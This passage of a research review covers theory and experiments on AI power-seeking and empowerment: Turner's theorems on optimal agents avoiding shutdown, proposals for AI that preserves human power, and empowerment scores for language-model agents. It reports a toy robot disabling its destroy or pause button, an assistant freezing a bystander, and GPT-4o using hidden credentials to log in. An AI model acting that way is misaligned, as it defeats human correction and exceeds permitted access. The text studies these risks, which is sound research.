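The theory's most important application is to shutdown. Shutdown is an end state, meaning the agent can't leave it. If an agent can reach 1,000 end states with different rewards, and one of them is shutdown, then shutdown has the highest reward in only one of every 1,000 ways of assigning those rewards to the states. Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many such environments. The agent need not fear death or be rewarded for staying on, because shutdown rules out every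 other outcome.

They illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*, replacing its normal score with arbitrary rewards for different states of the game. When going left would mean immediate death, the best move under most reward functions is another direction, which keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available. Those outcomes include later deaths, because each "game over" screen shows the final positions and so counts as a different end state. The result therefore covers avoiding death at this point in the game, but doesn't guarantee that the player will try to live for ever.

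The theorem also does not make seeking POWER optimal by definition. In one of the paper's counterexamples, an agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 0.75 and another with 0.667. When rewards are drawn at random, the lower-POWER state is the optimal choice with a probability of two thirds. The higher-POWER state offers everything the other does and more, but for most goals it is a longer route. This result is possible because POWER averages how well the agent could do from a state, while the probability that a choice is optimal depends only on how often it comes out ahead.

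### Optimal agents and trained ones

The theorem is about optimal policies, which Turner and colleagues chose as a model of highly intelligent agents. Training rarely produces an optimal policy in a complicated world, and in many real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world. The researchers trained no agents and left extending the theory to learned behaviour for later work. They expected the main conclusions to carry over, but wrote that their results did not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

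Because POWER assumes optimal behaviour, it can rank two situations in the opposite order from what an actual agent would achieve. An optimal policy would win the lottery, since a buyer could in principle pick the winning ticket from the rack, but it would be odd to conclude that the buyer has the power to win. In a more formal example, an agent has an astronomically large number of actions to choose from in each of two situations. In the first, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In the second, there are three end states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and all the other actions lead to the third. POWER is higher in the second situation, yet an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly find both end states in the first and only one in the second.

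Turner and colleagues therefore defined a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows. Assuming uniform random rewards, this POWER at the start of the example is 0.5 before the agent has learned anything. It rises to 0.75 once the agent can choose among the three easily found end states, and to 0.833 once it can reach all five. Gregor and colleagues had similarly corrected empowerment by counting only options an agent could learn to carry out.

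Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extended the theory beyond optimal agents to "retargetable" decision-making procedures, which can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing settings such as the reward. According to the thesis, useful training processes are often retargetable, and the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

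The thesis applies this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a series of rooms. Since most of the outcomes lie beyond the first room, most reward settings favour leaving it. But if the agent never discovers how to leave, rewards elsewhere can't affect what it learns, and no choice of reward will get it to leave. An argument about trained agents therefore needs evidence about what they explore, as well as a count of possible outcomes.

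By then Turner thought that open questions about attainable utility preservation probably mattered little to the success of AI alignment, and in a note in the thesis encouraged readers who wanted to reduce extinction risk to work on something else. Turner still thought that the theory of power-seeking showed why alignment was so important, and put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent. That estimate doesn't follow from the theorems alone, because it also depends on judgements about future technology and how AI companies will behave.

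### Which goals are likely?

Turner and colleagues' result gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, but designers don't choose rewards that way. Someone who wants a machine to switch itself off after a job can reward it for doing so. If all the reward functions under consideration favour the off state, that state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues acknowledged both points but said that designers may still find it hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

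The assumption that goals are selected at random matters more for predictions than for the mathematics. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also used randomly selected desires to examine Bostrom's thesis in *Instrumental Convergence?*. Gallow observes that Bostrom urges humility about what a superintelligence will want, but not about how it will pursue it. Random selection is one way to express that humility, but not knowing a system's goal does not make all goals equally likely. Training tends to favour some goals over others, and evidence about which ones it favours would be more informative than treating them all as equally likely.

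The count also depends on how a designer divides the world into states. If the designer treats the four end states in the earlier example as one, POWER falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and empowerment falls from 2 bits to zero. If the designer instead splits the off state into a thousand trivially different versions and lets the agent choose among them, shutting down becomes the option with the most outcomes. Empowerment researchers face the same difficulty when they choose what an agent's sensors can distinguish.

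Finally, an agent can have many options without having power over people. The theorem treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, so it does not model humans who might lose what the agent gains. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents that barely discount the future would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking POWER would disempower other agents.

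### How much did POWER owe to empowerment?

Turner traces the theory to work on side effects. He explains in his thesis that he had set out to understand how agents affect the world around them, and that the work on power-seeking arose "along the way". The mathematics fits this account. Attainable utility preservation measures how an action changes an agent's ability to achieve each of several goals, and POWER averages the same kind of ability over a distribution of goals.

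The thesis also uses POWER in a new analysis of side effects, in which an agent starts work before a person has told it the real objective. In a simple version of this problem, the agent's best strategy is a compromise between average reward now and POWER when the instruction arrives. Keeping options open is useful because the agent will use them for a goal the person chooses.

Citations show that the researchers knew about empowerment. The later version of the 2019 paper cites the survey by Salge and colleagues and four papers on using empowerment to help or hinder people, including the game companion and its hostile counterpart. It does not cite the founding papers of 2005. An appendix presents empowerment as a rival measure that gives the wrong answer in some cases. The discussion cites the experiments with human empowerment as evidence that it would be bad for an agent to disempower people.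 The proofs don't rely on either passage.

None of the paper's five authors worked on the empowerment papers it cites. Its acknowledgements include Victoria Krakovna, who developed relative reachability, but nobody from the Hertfordshire group. Two of the authors were at Berkeley, where Du and colleagues worked on assistance through empowerment at around the same time. A shared university is weak evidence of influence, especially since the paper cites that work and uses a different measure.

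Empowerment and POWER resemble each other most in their mathematics. When an agent can choose freely among permanent end states and the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, empowerment of E bits corresponds to a POWER of 2ᴱ/(2ᴱ + 1). Turner's thesis also includes a conjectured inequality between the two measures. But any sensible measure of options would rank four end states above one, so agreement in such cases doesn't show that one measure came from the other. POWER also requires a distribution of goals, which empowerment was meant to do without, and its definition doesn't use mutual information or a channel.

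Empowerment contributed indirectly to the theory of power-seeking. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues discussed penalising it to limit side effects, the problem that Turner's early work also addressed. Turner and colleagues' paper on power-seeking mentions empowerment, but its definitions and proofs rely instead on optimal value, the quantity on which attainable utility preservation was built.

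## Could an AI be made safe by having it preserve human power?

The thesis of instrumental convergence applies to people as well as machines. If money, health, knowledge and freedom help with almost any human aim, an AI could help people by giving them more of these, without knowing their particular aims. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell (2022) argued that a safe AI would need almost no other goal.

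In the post, Cannell connected Omohundro's argument about power-seeking machines to the research on empowerment. Cannell quoted Klyubin and colleagues at length and credited them with recognising the same principle in 2005.

### Help without knowing the goal

A common plan for making an AI safe is to teach it human values. Those values are complicated, differ between people and change, so errors in an AI's model of them are likely to grow over time. Cannell proposes having the AI preserve human power instead, which doesn't require such a model. Even people who disagree about how to spend the next thousand years can agree that they would rather be alive, healthy, informed and rich when they decide.

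In a comment, Cannell put the idea as a limit. Let V(wₜ) be how good the world is at time t by a person's own values, and P(wₜ) how much power the person has at that time. As the discount factor β approaches 1, so that distant times count almost as much as near ones,

best plan for Σₜ βᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ best plan for Σₜ βᵗ V(wₜ).

Cannell presented this as a consequence of theorems about instrumental convergence, but the theorem of Turner and colleagues does not show that a single plan suits nearly every goal. In the example with three end states, the side with fewer options is still better under a third of the possible orderings of rewards.

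Cannell's second argument is that an AI could feasibly compute a person's empowerment. A selfish AI would have to find itself in its own predictions of the future, estimate how much power it has there, and act to raise the estimate. An altruistic AI could run the same calculation on a person instead. Anyone who objects that nobody can compute a person's empowerment would have to explain how the selfish AI computes its own. This is a strong reply to purely technical objections, although an AI has direct access to its own actions and has to observe or guess a person's.

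As early evidence, Cannell cited an experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques in which a simulated assistant tried to give another agent more reachable states. The assistant opened a door for the other agent. When it planned far enough ahead, it also moved aside to let the other agent into a tunnel with a reward at the end. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because the tunnel offered few options.

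Cannell conceded that an altruistic AI would begin by gathering power, since power helps with altruistic goals too. People would therefore find it hard to tell an altruistic AI from a selfish one by its words or actions, and would have to rely on tests in simulated worlds and tools for inspecting its internals. Cannell also wrote that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, is useful only if the AI starts with the wrong objective. But if a selfish AI looks the same as an altruistic one at first, people have good reason to want an AI they can correct.

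### Replies on the forum

Charlie Steiner objected that an AI that only wants a person to be powerful doesn't care what the power is for. It would even oppose the person using their power, because using power often reduces it. Steiner also argued that changing values tend to drift toward wanting power for its own sake. An ordinary person, a sadist and a machine that wants paperclips would all end up with this same goal, which would retain no trace of their original values.

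Cannell answered that for any reasonable values, the path that builds power is also the best long-term path, and that conflicts come from impatience. A learned model of human values could cover people's short-term wishes, which is why the title includes the word "almost". That would let someone buy an expensive dinner, but it doesn't fully answer Steiner, because people eventually have to turn power into something else, and an objective that counts only power never rewards doing so.

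Another commenter imagined an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to hand over on Tuesday, or brainwashing the person into wanting more power, so that the person gathers more resources from Tuesday onwards. The commenter couldn't see how the formula would score the first option higher. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people could create wealth more effectively itself. If so, brainwashing would be unnecessary, but the formula still would not count it as a harm.

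A commenter called JenniferRM imagined spending 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then deciding to die. Cannell agreed that an AI concerned only with a person's empowerment would not want the person to give up, but thought this was an advantage of the proposal, because most people who want to die would accept a way to end their suffering and live. Someone else pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries.

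People also give up options for reasons other than suicide, as when tourists board submarines or protesters have themselves tied to trees. Another commenter argued that people need to be able to commit to a decision even when it reduces their options, and cited the copilot in *AvE* that kept a lander hovering. Cannell thought the game was too short to count, and that landing would give the most empowerment if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life afterward. The commenter replied that the outcome then depends on the time horizon, since the craft hovers if the horizon is too short and people never get to spend their savings if it is too long.

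The most technical objection was that channel capacity can be high even when a person cannot choose a good outcome. An AI could sit someone in front of a box that encrypts whatever they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The capacity would be enormous because every action would make a difference. Cannell had raised a similar difficulty in the post. Some string of characters that you could type today would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so by a simple measure of channel capacity, that money is already within your reach. Cannell concluded that a practical measure should consider only what an agent could realistically work out.

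*My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, a reply post from November 2022, described drives such as the fear of heights as part of an approximation to a drive for empowerment, and warned that approximations tend to become inaccurate in new environments. Any version of human empowerment that an AI could compute would also be an approximation, and a powerful AI would create many new environments.

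### Learning a person's influence from experience

Cannell's post contained no algorithm. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) supplied one that works in larger worlds than *AvE* could handle. The team, from Berkeley and Princeton, included researchers from two branches of empowerment research. Anca Dragan had co-written *AvE*, and Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine had developed DIAYN.

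They use effective empowerment, the influence a person has while behaving as they normally do:

E = average of Σₜ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | sₜ).

Aₜ is the person's action at time t. S⁺ is the state after a random delay, with shorter delays more likely. The assistant tries to raise the whole sum, so it may act now to put the person in a more influential position later.

The algorithm, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), works as follows:

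1. The person and the assistant act together, and the program stores what happened.
2. One network, φ, turns the current state and both agents' actions into a list of numbers. A second, φ′, does the same without the person's action. A third, ψ, does it for a future state.
3. Training matches each situation with the future that really followed it, and separates it from futures taken from other episodes. The products φ·ψ and φ′·ψ then estimate how much likelier a future is in that situation than in general, on a logarithmic scale.
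4. The assistant receives the reward (φ − φ′)·ψ. Apart from a constant, this is the logarithm of how much the person's action changed the chance of what followed.

The lamp buttons that misfire one time in ten show why this works. If someone presses the two buttons equally often, pressing "on" raises the chance that the lamp is on from 0.5 to 0.9. The reward is therefore log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, when the button works, and log₂ 0.2, or −2.32 bits, when it misfires. The average is 0.53 bits, the same as before.

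Myers and colleagues also proved a link between this quantity and what people want:

√E ≤ (β/e) J.

J is the reward that the person collects on average over many possible goals, β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions, and e is about 2.718. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world.
- Every state is within reach under some behaviour of the person and the assistant.
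- The person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, though not always the best.
- The future counts almost as much as the present.

The result gives a lower bound on the average reward. Because of the square root, the assistant has to quadruple effective empowerment to double the bound. Raising the bound also doesn't guarantee a higher reward if the reward was already well above it. The first assumption matters most, because real people's goals are not spread evenly. As the researchers point out, a family with a new child has far fewer holiday options, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children.

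They first tested ESR in the block-moving grid from *AvE*. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly but eventually did as well as the older method. In harder versions with up to ten blocks, ESR did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

The second test was *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The table gives the average reward.

| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
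|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR outperformed the other two methods in all three kitchens, but the comparison was weak because neither of them clearly beat random actions in any kitchen. In one kitchen, the ESR assistant waited until the simulated person had put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. The simulated person was a program that imitated human players, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would respond. The assistant also has to see the person's actions and learn by trial and error.

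Effective empowerment doesn't count options that a person has but doesn't use. In principle, an assistant could raise the score of someone who nearly always presses the "on" button by getting them to press both buttons equally often, which would give them no new options. Myers and colleagues also noted that the method could be used to handicap political opponents if it minimized empowerment instead of maximizing it, a change that had earlier turned a game companion into an enemy.

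### From channels to goals

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham took a different approach. In August 2025 they published *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which included a learning algorithm and a small simulation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gave the theory a firmer mathematical basis.

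They rejected channel capacity because it has no clear meaning in terms of attaining goals, which they regard as central to power. It also doesn't account for people's mistakes and provides no way to combine the power of several people. Their alternative draws on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which measures how well off people are by what they are able to do. The robot considers all the goals a person might have and estimates how likely the person would be to attain each one, without ever guessing what the person actually wants.

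A goal g is a set of states that someone might want to bring about. C(s), the person's capability for that goal in state s, is 1 if s already fulfils the goal. Otherwise,

C(s) = γ × average of C(s′) over the possible next states s′,

and C is zero if everything ends with the goal unfulfilled. The average depends on how the robot and other people behave, and on a model of how this person acts when pursuing g. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay.

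Heitzig and Potham call this a hybrid between reachability and attainable utility, citing both Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues. It combines the ability to reach a state with the ability to do well at many goals, but measures these abilities in the person instead of the agent. The 2026 paper also cites Klyubin and colleagues, Salge and Polani, and Myers and colleagues, though not Cannell. The paper therefore combines research on empowerment and side effects in both its mathematics and its references.

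A person's individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. If someone can attain any of k goals with certainty, I is log₂ k, the same as empowerment. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than doubtful ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. The table compares the two measures, ignoring delay and counting only final outcomes as goals.

| Situation | Empowerment | Individual power (ζ = 2) |
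|---|---|---|
| Two reliable lamp buttons | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each button misfires one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| The lamp is always on | 0 | 0 |
| The lamp is on or off at random | 0 | −1 |
| A keyboard leads to 1,024 outcomes by a code the person can't read | 10 | −10 |

The last row is a small version of the encrypting box from the forum. The person can do no better than guess at random, so the chance of attaining any particular goal is 1 in 1,024. This is a great deal of control as measured by channel capacity, but not as measured by individual power. The full definition in the 2026 paper also requires some goal to cover the present state, which stops individual power from falling below zero.

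Heitzig and Potham proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only one formula for I meets all their conditions. For example, it must not matter which goal is which, adding an unreachable goal must change nothing, and power must add up across independent situations. But they chose the formula for C because it was the simplest of those that met its own conditions.

One condition, that power rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, is open to dispute. By the table's method, someone with a 50 per cent chance at each of two goals has −1 bit of power, while someone with a 90 per cent chance at one and 10 per cent at the other has −0.29. The robot would therefore prefer to make one goal nearly certain and the other nearly hopeless, even though it doesn't know which one the person wants.

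A relation between individual power and Klyubin's empowerment has been proved only for a fully rational person making a single choice, with each outcome counted as a separate goal. If ζ is 1, individual power is at least as large as empowerment. With the faulty lamp buttons, for instance, individual power is 0.85 bits and empowerment is 0.53. For larger ζ, individual power is at least empowerment minus a penalty for unpredictable outcomes. The bound fails for people who make mistakes, as the unreadable keyboard shows. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that something similar holds for sequences of choices, but have not proved it.

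### Sharing power between people

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ is positive. A person with little power contributes a large term to the sum and lowers P, while a person with enormous power hardly affects it. The robot therefore gains more by helping the weak than the strong.

The 2025 paper recommends ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last choice between two options. If two people have 1 bit each and one loses it, no gain to the other can restore P. The protection is weaker with more people. If three people have 1 bit each, the robot can make up for one person's loss by giving the other two more than 2 bits each (more than four options).

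The 2026 paper gives the general rule that gains to k others who start with 1 bit each can never make up for one person's loss if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. For this to hold against eight billion such people, ξ would have to be about 33. The protection is stronger if the others already have many options, because they have less to gain. At ξ = 1, it would take more than 512 people with 10 bits each to outweigh the loss.

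Two more formulas combine P over time and over uncertain futures, and both penalise unevenness. The robot then maximises the result "softly", choosing better actions more often than worse ones instead of always taking the best. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation could sacrifice those aspects.

### What such a robot would do

The simulation in the 2025 paper had one robot and one person in a small grid. A locked door stood between the person and a goal that the robot didn't know about, and only the robot could open the door. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Because the simulation had only one person, it could not test how the robot would share power among several people.

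Most of the other predictions come from toy models that Heitzig and Potham solved mathematically. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. The best number is

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where β again measures how consistently the person chooses well. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, it is 19. A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as it could, so this is an improvement, but the person would still pick the intended option only 53 per cent of the time. With ζ = 3, the menu shrinks to about 10 options and the person succeeds about 70 per cent of the time.

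Another model shows when a robot would ask for confirmation. Suppose a person makes a mistake one time in ten and discounts each step of delay by 1 per cent. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability for the intended result is 0.89. Asking once first raises this to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly, so the robot asks once and then obeys. In a third model, the robot gains by openly committing to a course of action, because a rational person who knows what it will do can plan better.

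The case for corrigibility depends most on a model with two buttons. The person can pause the robot with one and destroy it with the other, and the robot can disable either. In most settings of the model, the robot disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press it too often or considers its help too valuable. In one calculation, the person had 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without. The robot left the pause button working only if the chance of someone pressing it at each step was below about 1 in 11.

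According to their approximation for large amounts of power, this limit is roughly 1 divided by the number of bits the robot adds. A more useful robot therefore tolerates less risk of a pause. As in Salge and Polani's conjecture, a person's ability to stop the robot depends on the robot's forecasts. A robot that asks before acting but disables its destroy button accepts correction only while it predicts that correction will increase human power.

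In Potham's work with Heitzig, corrigibility is a by-product of caring about human power in general, so the AI can become less corrigible when the two conflict. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, instead propose an AI whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. A 2024 forum post that introduced this proposal links to Cannell's post.

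Heitzig and Potham list several further behaviours that they do not formally analyse. They expect the robot usually to divide resources equally, and to follow social norms because people can plan better when others behave predictably. They also expect some behaviour that people might not want, including manipulation.

### Bystanders

*AvE* and ESR each helped one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examined how such help can reduce someone else's power. Researchers at the University of Washington generated hundreds of five-by-five grids with walls and boxes, each containing an assistant, its user and a bystander. Both people kept getting new destinations. The researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment, three steps ahead, under the trained assistant and under one that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 grids in which the trained assistant lowered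 the bystander's empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes beside it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes beside it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. An assistant that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander when the user was near. The researchers suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant that used empowerment had less reason to interfere, because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

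Other losses were less deliberate. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The paper's definition counts any loss, however small, so the percentages show how often bystanders lost influence but not how much.

As a remedy, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 grids where the assistant had harmed the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The researchers found no neutral way to weight the two people, and doubted that an assistant could know enough about every bystander.

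Heitzig and Potham's formula offers a stricter remedy. Suppose an action would raise the user from 3 bits to 5 and lower the bystander from 1 bit to 0. An assistant that maximized the simple sum would take this action, since the sum rises from 4 to 5. If it maximized P instead, with ξ = 1, it would not, because P falls from 0.68 to −0.04. But nobody has yet tested the formula in these grids, and it requires a model of everyone affected.

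### Giving up options

The goal-based measure partly answers the objection that people want to commit themselves. If having a child or landing a spacecraft is among the possible goals, a robot that always prevented it would lower the person's power. That is why Heitzig and Potham's robot eventually obeys an irreversible command. But carrying out the decision also lowers the person's power by removing other options, so the robot still has a reason to delay.

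Self-harm is a harder case. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to provide the means only if it believes the person probably won't use them. JenniferRM's imagined 500-year-old would therefore be given the means only while not wanting to use them.

They suggest a compromise in which the robot gives more weight to goals the person seems to have. Du and colleagues had also proposed combining empowerment with goal inference, and Cannell wanted to use learned values for the short term. All three proposals would make commitments easier but bring back the problem of working out what people want.

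### Robots that gather power, and wrong models of people

Cannell accepted that a helpful AI would first build up its own power. Heitzig and Potham describe a subtler case, in which a robot does research and shares all its findings, but only the robot can understand some of them. Both the person and the robot gain power, but the robot gains more. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if human power keeps rising. It would become a problem if the robot later failed or changed its aims, since people would then depend on something they could not replace.

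As a safeguard, they propose making the robot plan as if, at every step, there were a small chance that it would break down or start working to reduce human power. It would then have a reason to avoid making people dependent on it. They have not tested this. They also suggest forbidding a robot with another task from acting in ways that reduce people's power in the long run.

All these calculations depend on the robot's model of people. In the menu example, suppose the robot believes that β is 3 when it is 2. It offers 19 options and expects the person to have 2.4 bits of power, but the person has only 0.69 bits. Six options would have given the person 1.09 bits. This kind of error is particularly dangerous because a model that overrates people makes the robot's work look more successful. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and ask for independent teams to try to break the whole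 approach.

Even with a correct model, the robot might encourage people to hold false beliefs about one another if those beliefs would help them cooperate better. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing any gap between what people believe about others and what the robot predicts. The list of goals can also mislead the robot, because a goal split into many slight variations counts many times. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state of the world as a goal, but the result then depends on how the designer divides the world into states, as it did for POWER.

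## Does empowerment mean the same thing in work on language models?

Language models now work as agents that browse websites, use software tools and write code. Some researchers use empowerment to score what these agents can do, and others use it to train assistants that leave decisions to their users. A growing body of work studies human disempowerment, most of it without a formula. Empowerment research has also borrowed from work on language models. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) takes a method for picking the best of several answers sampled from a language model and uses it with empowerment to choose exploratory actions in simulated locomotion tasks.

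### Scoring agents without a list of goals

Tests of AI agents usually consist of hand-written tasks, which take a lot of work to make and cover only the goals their designers thought of. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) proposes empowerment as an additional score that doesn't require such tasks. The score is effective empowerment, the measure Myers and colleagues applied to people in 2024, averaged over the states the agent reaches when it behaves as it normally does. An agent that goes round in circles scores low because its actions hardly change what comes later.

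Text makes this hard to calculate because different strings can describe the same state. A program that counts distinct strings would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states. The researchers' algorithm, EELMA, first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It then estimates the influence of the agent's actions by making the same kind of comparison as the 2024 method, with and without the action.

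Song and colleagues checked EELMA's estimates in small grids and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could also estimate empowerment by counting outcomes directly. The two methods ranked states similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When the researchers reworded the descriptions of the grid, direct counting was typically off by 0.30 bits and EELMA by 0.05. The score also varied with the agents' ability. When the agents were not told to reason before acting, their empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle.

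The more realistic test used WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites. Four models tried tasks on a code-hosting site, a forum, a shop and the shop's administration pages. On three of the sites, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94. The shop showed no such relationship, and the researchers suspect that reasoning about prices limited the models' performance there. Across all 16 pairs of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures of variety in an agent's behaviour had weaker correlations (−0.04 to 0.16).

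Reward here means discounted reward, which falls with every extra step. On the forum, OpenAI's o3 completed more tasks than the older GPT-4o (18 of 105, compared with 15 of 106), but GPT-4o had the higher empowerment (0.71 bits, compared with 0.39). GPT-4o also had the higher discounted reward, because it needed fewer steps. GPT-4o completed only 13 to 15 per cent of its tasks on each site, so the study does not show whether the correlation holds for today's much stronger agents.

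The empowerment score counts any distinguishable result, whether or not it helps with the task. In 40 per cent of its attempts on the forum, a Qwen model left the test site for the real Reddit, where it reached many new pages and scored well without completing its tasks. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, three sizes of Qwen model completed only 3 to 7 per cent of the retail tasks, and the smaller ones had higher empowerment scores. They invented tool calls, and each mistake produced a different error message, which counted as another distinguishable result.

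Song and colleagues also tried using the score as an alarm. They removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages and put the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o found them and logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. Typing a valid password scored 0.15 bits on average and typing an invalid one scored −0.11, a statistically significant difference. The true quantity can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation. This use resembles the 2016 idea of penalising an agent for its influence, except that the score would alert a person instead of changing the agent's reward.

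### Is this still channel capacity?

Effective empowerment differs from channel capacity because it depends on what each model does, as a score that ranks models must. Capacity depends only on the channel, so two models with the same available actions on the same website have the same capacity. Capacity is also much harder to compute.

The two quantities are still related. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves that the information an agent's actual behaviour sends into the future can't exceed capacity, since capacity is the maximum over all the ways the agent could behave. Song and colleagues calculated both quantities in their small games. As they added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below capacity, and their rewards fell too.

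However, an agent's effective empowerment can fall below capacity for reasons unrelated to ability. Suppose an agent understands the two reliable lamp buttons and always does what its task requires. Its effective empowerment is 1 bit if half of its tasks require the lamp to be on, but zero if all of them do. EELMA does not take the goals as input, but they affect the result because they determine the agent's actions. Scores for different models are therefore comparable only if the models had the same tasks. Klyubin and colleagues avoided this dependence by taking the maximum over all action distributions.

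### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* starts from a common annoyance. A coding assistant suggests a long block of code, the programmer accepts it, and then has to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. Five of the paper's six authors had worked on the 2024 method for assisting people without inferring their goals. They now wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a choice to make. They train it as follows:

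1. Take a finished program and pick a random point in it.
2. Use a language model to calculate how probable the text after that point is, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
3. Find the longest stretch for which −log₂ of its total probability stays below a threshold, η.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

For example, suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 98, 95, 90 and 50 per cent. The first three together have a probability of 84 per cent, which is 0.26 bits. The fourth brings the total to 1.26 bits. This exceeds an η of 0.32, so the training example ends after the third token and the programmer writes the fourth.

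The method is related to empowerment because the uncertainty about a programmer's next token limits how much information that token can carry about the later program. If the token is easy to predict, the programmer gains little influence by typing it, so the assistant may as well type it. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give the programmer much influence. The wording of a comment, for example, can be hard to predict and affect nothing else in the program. A variable name is also hard to predict, and because it recurs throughout the program, choosing it may carry as much information as choosing an algorithm. The method therefore uses a rough upper limit on effective empowerment, and calculates neither effective empowerment itself nor capacity.

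The researchers first tested the assistant on 554 problems from a coding benchmark, with a language model acting as the programmer. The simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens. On average, training the assistant nearly tripled the programmer's success rate compared with a baseline trained on suggestions of fixed length. The method also did best on a measure that gave less credit for a correct program when the programmer had to read and write more text.

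Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. One had the new training, and the other was the original model with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the trained one. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and later deleted about a quarter fewer characters per accepted suggestion. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long.

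These results show that people liked short, confident suggestions. They are weaker evidence that the assistant gave people more influence over their programs, which the study did not measure. The human study also lacked the simulations' fixed-length training baseline and used a much looser threshold. Its threshold, η = 4, lets a training example continue until its total probability drops to about 6 per cent, whereas the simulations stopped at 80 per cent.

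The paper's ethics statement warns that someone could create a general power-seeking agent by training an assistant to empower itself. Song and colleagues measure that kind of empowerment and treat a high score mainly as a sign of capability.

### Losing influence together

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a different kind of loss in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Their argument doesn't require any AI to seek power. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative, but it would have less reason to listen to them if its taxes came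 from AI companies instead.

Competition would drive the change, since a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Attempts to repair one system could also weaken another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it gains economic power over them when they have less economic power to influence it.

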